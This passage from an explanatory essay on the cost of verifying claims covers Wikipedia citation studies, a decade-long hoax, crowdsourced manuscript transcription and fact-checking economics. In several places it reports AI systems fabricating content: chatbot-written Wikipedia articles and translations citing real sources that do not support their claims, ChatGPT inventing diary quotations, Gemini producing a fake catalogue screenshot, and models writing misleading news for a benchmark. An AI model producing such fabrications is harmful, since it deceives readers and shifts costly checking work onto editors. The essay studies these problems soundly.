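Another way to measure checking is to compare the claims in articles with the sources they cite. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,485 English articles about notable people in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*. They split sentences into small factual claims and looked for supporting evidence in the source cited for each sentence. In the part of the dataset they analyzed, 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles had no support in the cited sources that were accessible.

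A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned most of the labels. The researchers first judged 160 claims themselves, with two people on each claim, and used the results to choose the model's instructions. The human judgments scored 0.54 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the model's judgments raised the score to 0.65. So the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the people didn't agree very closely.

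People disagreed even more in an earlier study. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) asked five crowd workers per claim whether a passage from the cited source gave full, partial or no evidence for it. Agreement on a similar scale was only 0.11. These cases were probably harder than average, because the researchers chose claims for which their software ranked a different source above the cited one, and the workers saw only one passage. Still, a reader with the text on screen can find it hard to decide whether it supports a claim, and a low-paid rater of chatbot answers would face the same difficulty.

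The 26.5% also isn't an error rate, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it. Wikipedia's editors often cite a source once for a whole paragraph, or put several citations at the end, so the support for a sentence may be in a source attached to a neighboring sentence. But the study covered only sentences with citations, and Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be even lower across all the sentences that should have a citation.

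The study's most important limitation for archival claims is that it left out print and paywalled sources, because the researchers couldn't check them at scale. They note that many Wikipedia articles rely heavily on copyrighted books and paywalled articles, which are legitimate sources. The result therefore describes the claims that are easiest to check.

Suppose that a fifth of all cited claims depend on the excluded sources, and that the other four-fifths fail at the measured rate of 26.5%. The overall share of unsupported claims could then be anywhere from 21.2% (0.8 × 26.5%), if every claim with an excluded source were supported, to 41.2%, if none were. Editors who work from books may be more careful than average, or some may be less careful because they have noticed that nobody checks their references. The data aren't enough to tell which.

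### Ten years of invented Russian history

A contributor known as Zhemao went undetected on the Chinese-language Wikipedia from 2012 to 2022 while writing interconnected articles that mixed real medieval Russian history with fiction. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports 206 new articles, contributions to hundreds more, and several million words in total. Zhemao had started in 2010 with false stories about Heshen, a corrupt Chinese official, before turning to Russia.

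In an apology she posted after she was exposed, Zhemao wrote that she was a housewife with a high-school education. She said she couldn't read Russian, so she ran Russian sources through translation software and made up details to fill the gaps. These inventions left new gaps, which she wrote more articles to fill. She had lied about herself for years, but her account fits the articles, which attached imaginary people and events to real places and a real rivalry between the principalities of Tver and Moscow.

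Some of her references were to works that didn't exist, such as a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia. Others were to real works that didn't contain what she attributed to them. Chinese editors would have needed to find obscure books and read them in Russian to check the references, and few did.

Editors had other reasons to trust her. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate in world history from Moscow State University, and she used at least four other accounts to support her work, including one in which she posed as a doctoral student at Peking University. An experienced editor gave her an award in early 2022. Editors chose her article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people as a "featured article", a label for the encyclopedia's best work, and versions of it appeared in the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias. A volunteer editor told Vice that editors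 check new content only for plagiarism and proper sources. They assumed in good faith that the sources matched the text.

Yifan, a fantasy novelist, exposed her after he came across an article while looking for ideas. It described a silver mine at Kashin where 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had supposedly worked. When he looked for more information, he found that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist. A footnote to a passage about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. He asked Russian speakers to look up other references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions didn't exist. Kashin is a real town, but it never had the mine. Yifan published his findings on the question-and-answer site Zhihu in June 2022.

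The difficulty of checking explains only part of the delay. Confirming what a Russian book contained took a Russian speaker and a copy of the book, but anyone could have compared the Chinese articles with the Russian ones, and the title of the mining paper was enough to raise suspicion. Editors missed these clues because they had no reason to look for them. Zhemao's long footnotes and apparent expertise made checking seem unnecessary, and her invented supporters made editors less likely to start.

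Cleaning up took much more work than finding the first false article. According to Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which excerpts Vice's report, volunteers reviewed roughly 300 articles and consulted experts. By 17 June they had deleted most of the fictitious entries, though review of the housewife's other edits continued into July. An official notice warned that some affected entries might remain and that the false information might have spread to other platforms.

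Zhemao's hoax shows how long false claims can last when each has a plausible source that the usual checkers can't read. A foreign language and some obscure books were enough to sustain it, and none of the claims depended on an archive. We can't judge from one famous hoax how common such inventions are, because undiscovered ones can't be studied.

### AI-written articles with real sources

Zhemao took ten years to write her 206 articles, and chatbots have made similar text much quicker to produce. Some of the best evidence of the effect on Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to contribute and brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. In January 2026, it published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which describes a review of the articles its participants had created since 2022.

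The organization ran all 3,078 new articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 going through the flagged articles.

Wiki Education expected to find many invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. The more common problem was what Wikipedia calls failed verification, in which a citation leads to a real source that doesn't contain the claim. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles had this problem, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence did. The great majority of these articles would have passed a check that their sources existed. Wiki Education reports that most of the edits it removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

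Checking and repairing the articles took far longer than the contributors had probably spent creating them. Wiki Education doesn't give the number of staff or hours, but if five people had each spent a full 160-hour month on the work, the average would be about four and a half hours per article. The organization concluded that its staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in much less time than it takes to verify AI-written ones. This may be because an author who starts from a source knows where each fact came from, while a checker has to search the whole source for something that may not be in it.

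The lack of a comparison group is a serious objection to using these results as evidence about AI. The staff reviewed only the flagged articles, so the failure rate among the other 2,900 is unknown. Articles written by people also contain plenty of unsupported claims. If each claim had a 26.5% chance of being unsupported, as in the study of biographies, and the claims failed independently, an article with ten claims would have a 95% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Depending on how many unsupported claims it takes for an article to fail, a failure rate of two-thirds might not be unusual.

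In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. This is harder to explain away because the failure rate is so far above 26.5%. But the two studies used different methods and covered different kinds of article, and Wiki Education's reviewers knew the articles they were reading had been flagged. A fairer test would have reviewers check a mix of flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses without knowing which were which.

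Pangram seems to produce few false alarms on ordinary prose. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran it on student edits made between 2015 and the release of ChatGPT, and it classified all of them as human. It sometimes made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges that the organization has no good way to estimate how much AI text Pangram misses.

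### A ban on AI text

Wikipedia's editors responded to such problems by restricting the use of language models in writing articles. Under a guideline from 24 November 2025, editors should not use the models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026 they adopted a broader guideline, which prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two main exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for copyediting their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, and they may use a model to translate whole articles.

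Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the proposed guideline, which had overwhelming support. The stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, including verifiability. Workload also mattered. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that "editors were being overwhelmed" by reports about language models. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause more disruption than any human editor.

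The ban saves work because editors can remove text they recognize as AI-written without looking up every source. But it doesn't help when they fail to recognize AI text, and they will also remove some accurate text. A person can also write an equally badly sourced article by hand, as Zhemao did for most of her career.

Translation remains allowed, although it has caused some of the same problems. The nonprofit Open Knowledge Association pays translators to produce Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu looked up the page, and it didn't mention the family. He then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources, unsourced sentences, and paragraphs about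 an 1879 election that cited unrelated material.

The association's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. At 40 hours, that leaves two to eight hours to translate and check each article. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that translators had to check their text against the cited sources. He said some of the worst cases came from people who had produced an unusually large amount for the time they spent.

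Editors allowed the project to continue, but decided that a translator who gets four correct warnings for failed verification within six months will be blocked at the next offense. Other editors may then delete the translator's work without checking each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Normally, a citation protects a claim until somebody finds a specific fault, but after five proven failures the translator's remaining claims lose that protection.

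### Asking for the paragraph

Wiki Education asks for evidence sooner. When Pangram flags text that a participant has added to a live article, staff take it down and ask the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If they can, the text may go back, even if AI helped to write it. Staff then compare each sentence with a paragraph, which is much quicker than searching a whole book or article for support.

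The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. The organization introduced its training and automatic alerts in the autumn of 2025. It had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that autumn if the earlier trend continued, but Pangram flagged such text from only 5%. According to the July 2026 update, the share of student work flagged by Pangram, including drafts, had fallen from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10%. Of the instructors who received alerts and answered a survey, 87% found the alerts somewhat or very useful.

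None of these figures isolates the effect of asking for quotations, because students were also getting training, videos and warning emails, and some may have learned to disguise AI text so that Pangram wouldn't flag it. A lower rate of flagged text also doesn't directly measure accuracy. The most useful figure would be the share of challenged claims for which participants could produce a supporting paragraph, but Wiki Education hasn't published it. It does report that many instructors who tried to verify their students' flagged work came to agree that chatbots can't write verifiable Wikipedia text.

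The method also depends on the reviewer being able to open the source. If a student quotes a journal article, a staff member can usually find the paragraph online. A quotation from an undigitized letter is much weaker evidence, because ChatGPT can invent one, as it readily did with several lines of Setsuko's diary. Two participants in the 2006 debate on archival sources wanted a scan of the document itself, which would have been better evidence at the time. But Gemini can now produce a fake screenshot of a catalogue, as it did for Lyn James, so an editor may also need to check the scan with the archive.

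## What does crowdsourced transcription show about checking with few experts?

In crowdsourced transcription, the checker can see the source page, which Wikipedia's editors often can't do when they judge a claim. An archive or university puts photographs of handwritten documents online, volunteers type out what they read, and a small staff decides whether to accept the result. Some of these projects have timed their staff's checks and measured how often volunteers agree with each other and with experts. This setting is comparable to checking archival claims, but it isn't a direct test because the volunteers are copying a document they can see.

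### Every page, or only the disagreements

In *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription*, Brumfield (2012) divides volunteer projects into two groups. In what he calls single-track projects, one volunteer produces a transcript and others correct it. Often the last corrector is an expert, who compares the transcript with the image and approves or rejects it. That expert has to check every page, however good the volunteers are, so twice as many pages take about twice as much expert time.

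In multi-track projects, two or more volunteers transcribe the same image without seeing each other's work, and a program compares the results. The project accepts transcriptions that match, and an expert or a trusted volunteer resolves any differences. Suppose two volunteers each copy the same 1,000 census entries and disagree on 100 of them. The expert checks only those 100, but the volunteers have typed 2,000 entries between them. The method works best for short, structured records such as census entries and ships' logs, because long passages of prose are harder to line up and compare.

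Some projects go further and let volunteers replace the experts. FamilySearch Indexing, a genealogical project, promotes volunteers to reconcilers, who settle disagreements between transcribers, once enough of their entries have matched another volunteer's or been upheld by a reconciler. The supply of checkers can then grow with the number of volunteers. But someone who makes the same mistakes as everyone else will also match, and paying raters for agreement would have the same weakness.

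Another project, Written Rummage, tested whether its proofreaders were paying attention. It paid online workers about eight cents a page to transcribe 19th-century diaries, then planted extra words or characters in the transcripts before other workers proofread them. If a proofreader removed the planted errors, the project took this as a sign that they had made a good-faith effort to fix the rest. This test catches people who don't look at the page, but it is much less likely to catch someone who looks carefully and misreads a name, because a plausible misreading is harder to spot than a stray word.

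### Checking Bentham's handwriting

The best evidence on expert time comes from Transcribe Bentham, a single-track project that University College London opened to the public in September 2010. Volunteers transcribe the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), which run to about 100,000 pages. His handwriting was often awful and got worse with age. Volunteers also add mark-up, tags that record features such as deletions and insertions. A staff member then checks each transcript against the image, corrects it, and locks it against further edits.

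Causer, Grint and colleagues (2018), in *Making such bargain*, analyzed 4,364 approved transcripts that volunteers had submitted between October 2012 and June 2014. Staff spent an average of 207 seconds checking each one, and typically made three changes to the text and five to the mark-up. They altered about 1% of the 1.18 million words and left the text of 46% of the transcripts untouched. Another 8% needed ten or more changes to the text, usually because the volunteer couldn't read a passage or had missed one.

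Checks averaged 364 seconds until mid-July 2013, when the project introduced a new version of its website, and 141 seconds after that. The new site let volunteers preview their mark-up, and the average number of mark-up corrections fell from eight to four. But the later transcripts were also shorter, about a third of them were letters, which are often easier to read than Bentham's philosophical drafts, and the staff had had more practice. The shorter length explains only part of the drop in checking time, since the time per word also fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.57 seconds.

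Before the redesign, a small number of poor transcripts took up much of the staff's time. The 17% of transcripts that took ten minutes or more to check accounted for 45% of checking time. Afterwards, only 2% took that long. Helping volunteers avoid the worst problems therefore saved more time than improving the typical transcript would have, because its text was already good.

The 1% figure is the share of words that staff changed. It may understate the error rate, because a misreading that the checker overlooked counts as correct and nobody compared these transcripts with a separate expert version. Staff took 141 seconds to check an average of 248 words, or about 105 words a minute including corrections, which is quick for difficult handwriting. The team says that approval is partly an impressionistic judgment and that few transcripts are perfect. Staff ask whether a transcript is good enough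 for public searching and as a starting point for scholarly editors.

### Did the volunteers save money?

Causer, Grint and colleagues estimate that a researcher would need 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) to transcribe a page, at a cost of £18.35. By the end of the study, checking a volunteer's transcript took 141 seconds and cost about £0.97. The ratio of verification cost to generation cost, V/G, is therefore 141/2,700, or about 0.05.

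If volunteers transcribed the remaining 61,110 pages and a researcher checked them, the project would avoid about £1.06 million in staff costs. Subtracting the £589,000 it had already received in grants leaves around £500,000. This projection leaves out the cost of supporting volunteers, managing and hosting the site, and storing the data.

Those omissions could matter a lot. Suppose the project needed one full-time coordinator at the researcher's hourly rate, or about £40,000 for a year of 1,650 hours. At the 2014 pace of about 5,564 pages a year, volunteers would take 11 years to finish the remaining pages, and the coordinator would cost about £440,000, which is most of the saving. But the estimate also leaves out benefits, such as the staff time that ready-made transcripts save when the university edits a new volume of Bentham's works. The alternative, years of transcription by paid staff,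 is also partly hypothetical, because the team thought it very unlikely that anyone would fund it.

The pilot had looked much worse. Causer, Tonra and Wallace (2012), in *Transcription maximized; expense Minimized*, found that crowdsourcing the transcription of complex manuscripts was not cost-effective in the first six months. Volunteers transcribed 1,009 manuscripts, at least in part. The two full-time researchers who ran the project could have transcribed around 2,400 in the same period if they had done nothing else. The team later described this estimate as impressionistic, but the gap is large enough that a moderate error wouldn't reverse the result.

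The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the project. In the pilot, staff spent their time setting up the project and supporting inexperienced volunteers. The later estimate is for checking work done mostly by experienced volunteers, after years of investment. The project team wrote for the British Academy in January 2013 that volunteers had submitted an average of 51 transcripts a week since the start of 2012. That was well below the pilot estimate of 92 a week for two researchers, though slightly above one researcher's share of about 46. Volunteers passed the two-researcher estimate in the spring and summer of 2014, when they averaged 129 pages a week, mainly because the project had received the Bentham family's letters from the British Library, which people enjoyed reading.

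By the end of 2012, more than 2,500 volunteers had registered, but only 318 had transcribed anything, and 15 of them had done the great majority of the work. The low cost of checking depended on these 15 people, who had effectively trained themselves to read Bentham's handwriting.

The team considered asking the most active volunteers to check other volunteers' transcripts. These volunteers weren't at all attracted by the idea, and they didn't want other volunteers checking their work either. The team also thought it would be exploitative to give them a job that staff had always done, so it dropped the idea and staff kept doing the checking. At 141 seconds a page, checking the remaining 61,110 pages would take staff about 2,400 hours.

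Correcting somebody else's draft isn't always this quick. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, had ten native speakers correct machine-made transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali. The work took an average of 30 hours for each hour of recorded speech. Transcribing speech and transcribing handwriting are different tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly.

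### Is it better to read alone?

Transcribe Bentham couldn't show whether several independent readers would do better than people who build on each other's work. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues tested this in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*. From January to September 2018, volunteers on Zooniverse, a large website for volunteer research, transcribed letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. About 1,600 logged-in volunteers worked independently, and a similar number used a collaborative version, where they could open earlier readings of a line and accept or edit them.

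Both versions used agreement among volunteers to decide when a line was finished. A program lined up the volunteers' readings word by word, chose the most common word in each position, and calculated the average number of votes for the chosen words. In one example, four people had transcribed a line, and the chosen words received 33 votes across ten positions, for a score of 3.3. A line was complete once it scored 3 or more. A letter left the queue when three people had marked it complete, or after 15 people had worked on it without reaching consensus. The project's researchers could then send lines with low scores to an expert.

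The score didn't always reflect quality. In another example, missing spaces caused the program to misalign five readings. The merged line made no sense, but it scored 3.125 and would have counted as complete.

To measure accuracy, an expert transcribed five letters totaling 19 pages. The collaborative transcripts were closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the independent ones on four, and one page was a tie. The reported p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for either method being better, would give about 0.042. With pages from only five letters, this is fairly weak evidence that collaboration improves accuracy in general.

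The accuracy measure includes the effects of omissions and technical faults, which contributed to especially large gaps between the collaborative and independent versions on three pages. Two of these pages combined small print with cramped handwriting. Many independent volunteers left out the handwritten lines, and the program ran lines of print together. The third page had no independent transcript to compare because of a technical fault. Without these three pages, the collaborative version's advantage was smaller but more consistent, so these problems don't explain the whole result.

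The difference in speed is clearer. The collaborative group had finished its letters by 22 October 2018, when the independent group was less than half done. Yet the collaborative group submitted only about 31% more lines during the experiment. Much of the remaining difference probably arose because its lines reached the required score more quickly. When volunteers opened an earlier reading, they accepted it without changes about 80% of the time.

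Agreement is therefore weaker evidence in the collaborative version, where readers see each other's answers. A score of 3 might mean that three people deciphered the line, or that one person deciphered it and two clicked to accept. The comparison with the expert is still valid because it measures accuracy directly.

### When can agreement replace an expert?

Suppose three people read a word that has two plausible readings, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. A majority vote is therefore right 97.2% of the time, without an expert.

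The gain disappears if all three tend to misread the same words, perhaps because an old letterform looks like a modern one. In the table below, every reader is still right 90% of the time. The middle row assumes that all three make the same mistake on 5% of words and that their other mistakes are independent.

| Readers' mistakes | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that a unanimous reading is wrong |
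|---|---|---|
| All independent | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| All shared | 90.0% | 10.0% |

A project that measures only how often its readers agree might conclude that readers who share all their mistakes are more reliable than independent readers, because they always agree. In fact, their majority is wrong more than three times as often. Adding readers doesn't solve this, and in the middle row the majority can be right at most 95% of the time, however many people take part.

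Old Weather, which asks volunteers to copy weather records from ships' logs, originally collected ten independent readings of each entry. According to Brumfield, the team found that three readings were as good as ten and reduced the number. If single readers were right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, going from three readers to nine would raise the majority's accuracy from 97.2% to 99.9%. The Old Weather team saw no such improvement. The readers may have been so accurate that three were enough, or nearly everyone may have made the same remaining mistakes. Comparing the volunteers' readings with each other can't tell these explanations apart, so somebody has to check a sample against a reliable version.

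### Agreement in a language nobody knew

Munyaradzi and Suleman (2013), in *Quality Assessment in Crowdsourced Indigenous Language Transcription*, made such a comparison for a difficult set of documents. In the 19th century, language researchers filled notebooks with stories in |Xam, a now-extinct southern African language, alongside English text, and volunteers transcribed both. Munyaradzi and Suleman's *A System for High Quality Crowdsourced Indigenous Language Transcription* reports that the transcription tool needed more than 300 diacritics, the marks that modify letters, and that the volunteers didn't know the language. They watched a short tutorial but took no test. The system gave each page to three people and classed it as inconclusive if more than five attempts produced no consensus.

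The researchers measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one version of a line into another, adjusted for length. Identical lines score 1. The volunteers' versions had an average similarity of 0.95 for the English text and 0.80 for the |Xam text. But the average was only 0.6475 when the researchers compared 186 |Xam transcriptions with an existing expert version. For two lines of 40 characters, a score of 0.80 means about nine changes, and 0.6475 means about 17.

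The volunteers' transcriptions were considerably closer to each other than to the expert text. Independent mistakes are unlikely to explain this. If two readers each get 64.75% of characters right and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on roughly 54% of characters at most (0.6475² + 0.3525²). The volunteers may have simplified or misread the same unfamiliar marks, or the expert may have followed conventions the volunteers didn't know.

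The size of the gap is uncertain. The similarity scores aren't exactly percentages of characters, and the two |Xam averages come from different numbers of transcriptions. The agreement results also count some pages that only one volunteer transcribed as perfect agreement.

Agreement was still useful, because the more closely volunteers agreed on a line, the closer it tended to be to the expert version. Munyaradzi and Suleman suggest sending lines with low agreement to additional readers. A project could also have its few experts check those lines first. But close agreement can't replace an expert unless someone has already tested, on similar documents, how often readers agree on a wrong answer. Experts make mistakes too, and some writing is illegible to everyone, so the expert version is only the best available standard.

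### The page is already on the screen

In all of these projects, somebody had found and photographed the documents before the volunteers began. Transcribe Bentham spent about £192,000 of its grants on digitization. Over all 100,000 pages, that is £1.92 a page, or about twice the cost of checking a transcript. Even that is low, because the project was photographing large numbers of papers already known to be in two London libraries. Getting the 1931 memo from The National Archives would cost £64, or 66 times the cost of a Bentham check.

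A Bentham checker also has to decide only whether the transcript matches the image, and never has to establish that a document doesn't exist. Even a perfect transcript doesn't show that the record is true. Some of the midshipmen who kept Old Weather's logs wrote "E" for "W" when they recorded their position, so an accurate transcript of those entries gives the wrong longitude.

Adding readers helps only if they can see something that bears on the answer. Three people transcribing a Bentham letter can each examine the handwriting and catch what another has missed. But if they were judging ChatGPT's quotations from Setsuko's diary without the diary, they would all have only the same fluent text to go on. If one of them found it convincing, the others probably would too, for the same reasons.

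## What do the economics of fact-checking show?

Professional fact-checkers have to find the evidence for or against a claim, whereas Bentham's transcribers started with the source in front of them. Somebody has to pay for that search. Most fact-checking concerns social media posts and political statements, so the figures below come from a comparable setting, and none of them measures the cost of checking an archival claim.

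### Hours and dollars per check

According to NYU's *True or false*, a summary of an interview study of fact-checkers, a checker chooses a claim, works out its context, consults data and experts, writes up the result, decides on a rating and publishes it. Fact-checkers rarely publish how many hours this takes or what it costs, so an estimate has to start from their output, staff and budgets.

The *2025 census* from the Reporters' Lab at Duke University (Ryan, 2025) reports 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide and about 38,000 articles in five months that carried ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognize fact-checks. That averages 17 articles a month per project, or about 206 a year. The true average is higher, because some projects don't use the tag. Full Fact, a British organization, reports in *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* that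 it checked 2,596 cases for Meta alone between January 2019 and January 2025. That is about 36 a month.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organizations in 71 countries. The median organization had a budget between $100,001 and $500,000 and employed six to ten people full time. At 206 checks a year, that comes to roughly $490 to $2,400 per check and, if a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year, 48 to 80 staff hours.

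Both ranges are probably too high for the checking itself, because the same budgets also pay for videos, management and often media literacy classes, and the count of checks leaves out untagged articles. But a few large organizations may publish much of the total, in which case a typical organization produces fewer than 206 checks and spends more on each. Still, the estimate suggests that a published check costs hundreds of dollars, even when nobody has to visit an archive.

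These costs force fact-checkers to be selective. According to PolitiFact, fact-checkers in Meta's program reviewed posts that Meta had surfaced and chose which to check by their own editorial standards. The program focused on claims that the evidence showed to be clearly misleading or false. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means the share of false verdicts doesn't measure how many posts in general are false.

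The share of fact-checking organizations that checked any historical claims fell from 59.9% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025, one of the steepest drops of any topic. The International Fact-Checking Network can't tell whether organizations narrowed their scope on purpose or ran short of money.

### A field that lost its largest customer

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, which paid professionals to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 160 projects worldwide were taking part in Meta's fact-checking program at the time. The program continued in other countries, but many participants depended on it for revenue. Of the 85 organizations that answered a question about Meta's share of their 2025 revenue, 37.7% got more than half from the company.

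*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts ten projects that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and the Irish outlet Logically Facts closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. By June 2026, 437 projects were active, about 4% fewer than a year earlier but more than twice as many as in 2016.

The remaining organizations are short of money. In the network's survey, 45.3% reported lower revenue in 2025, 38.3% had cut full-time staff, and 76% called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. These figures probably understate the damage, because organizations that had closed before the February 2026 survey were unlikely to answer it.

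In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. A note appears publicly only if contributors with different viewpoints support it. Meta says its American users now add twice as many notes a day as professionals added fact-checks. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note. On X, which has had such a system for longer, the figure was 20.5%. Like Wikipedia's editors, contributors choose what to work on, and they mostly don't pick the posts that professionals checked.

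That doesn't prove that the notes do less good. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* and found that people generally trust professionals more, but that professionals are slower and cover less. One of the studies compared professional and community fact-checking directly and found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation. In September 2026, Meta said it would extend Community Notes to sixteen Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company is suggesting its work with traditional fact-checkers could end.

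### Why don't the people who benefit pay?

If 200 people have read a chatbot's claim about the clerk in the 1931 memo, and each would pay 50p to know whether it is true, the answer is worth £100 to them in total. That is more than the £64.07 it costs to see the file. But nobody orders the check, because no single reader would spend £64 to settle a question worth 50p to them, and once somebody has published the answer, everyone else can read it for free.

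Fact-checks are close to what economists call a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A publisher could put fact-checks behind a paywall, but 96.4% of the organizations in the network's survey don't, because a correction does little good if the people who saw the false claim can't read it.

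Some people benefit from fact-checks they never see. In Meta's program, a "false" rating led the company to show the post to fewer people, so a check could keep a user from ever coming across a false health claim. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes research with AFP on the effect of such ratings.

A platform can pay for fact-checking on behalf of all its users, as Meta did, but its interests differ from theirs. Brandtzaeg and colleagues point out that misleading posts can bring in attention and advertising money, so a platform may lose income when it limits such posts. Grants are now fact-checkers' largest source of revenue, and they depend on a foundation's priorities.

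Unlike many public goods, checking is also hard for the buyer to judge. Someone who pays for a check of an archival quotation and gets a wrong verdict may never find out, because discovering the mistake would require another check. Economists call such a service a credence good. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes the same point about work that companies buy from AI systems, arguing that without an expert's evaluation, a customer may be unable to tell whether the work is correct, even after using it.

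A buyer who can't judge quality may pay by quantity. Morris (2025), in *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for US fact checkers*, discloses that Full Fact's income from Meta depended on how much checking it did. Payment by volume makes a claim that takes an hour to check more attractive than one that takes a week, though there is no sign that Full Fact lowered its standards. To protect quality, the international network's code requires members to document their sources well enough for others to repeat the check. This is easy when the evidence is a web page, but when it is a file at Kew, the second checker has to order the file again or trust the first checker's copy.

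### What has automation changed?

Fact-checkers have adopted AI quickly, mainly as an assistant. In 2025, 53.3% of surveyed organizations had built AI tools into their work, and 77.4% used AI for research. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead in their work within three years, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

Machines can do part of fact-checking much more cheaply than people. In the 2024 SAFE study, a language model split long answers into separate facts and checked each one with web searches, at about a twentieth of the cost of human annotators. Those annotators were crowd workers, though, and the study didn't compare the cost of checking text with the cost of writing it.

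*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. It used seven language models and seven prompting methods to produce misleading news articles on 60 topics. Some articles were invented and others distorted real reports. A checking agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web for evidence about the articles' claims. The table gives average costs per article, in US cents, for some of the models that wrote them.

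| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

The ratio of verification cost to generation cost varies mostly because the price of writing differs widely between models. Gemini's articles cost 33 times as much to write as Grok's, while the cost of checking stays between about 15 and 22 cents. When the price of text falls, the ratio therefore rises even if checking costs no more than before.

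Web searches account for nearly two-thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, so the agent's average of 11.46 cents per article pays for four or five searches. If searches were free, the average ratio would fall from 12 to about 4, and Grok's from 169 to about 56. The ratios leave out attempts in which a model refused or produced unusable output, so they somewhat overstate the advantage of someone trying to produce false articles in bulk.

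The agent's check costs 18 cents, thousands of times less than the estimate for a professional one, but it produces only a verdict. A professional may also interview people, and publishes an article at the end. The study doesn't establish how often an expert would agree with the agent's verdicts, because its human annotators didn't repeat the fact-checks. They read 100 of the articles without looking anything up and scored features such as how much work each would take to check.

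### What an index makes possible

Checks are cheapest when a program only has to look something up in a list. Scholarly references can be checked this way because databases such as OpenAlex list most published research. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections and a sample of articles from PubMed Central, a biomedical library.

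A program first searched for the titles in an index built from two databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then excluded references that didn't look academic and repaired titles the program had misread, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, because authors misspelled titles and cited obscure works. The researchers therefore used the rate of unmatched references before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on the Social Science Research Network. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

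They call this estimate conservative, partly because their matching allowed for spelling differences and covered only titles, but they assume that ordinary mistakes stayed about as common as before. The excess was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the idea that language models caused most of it.

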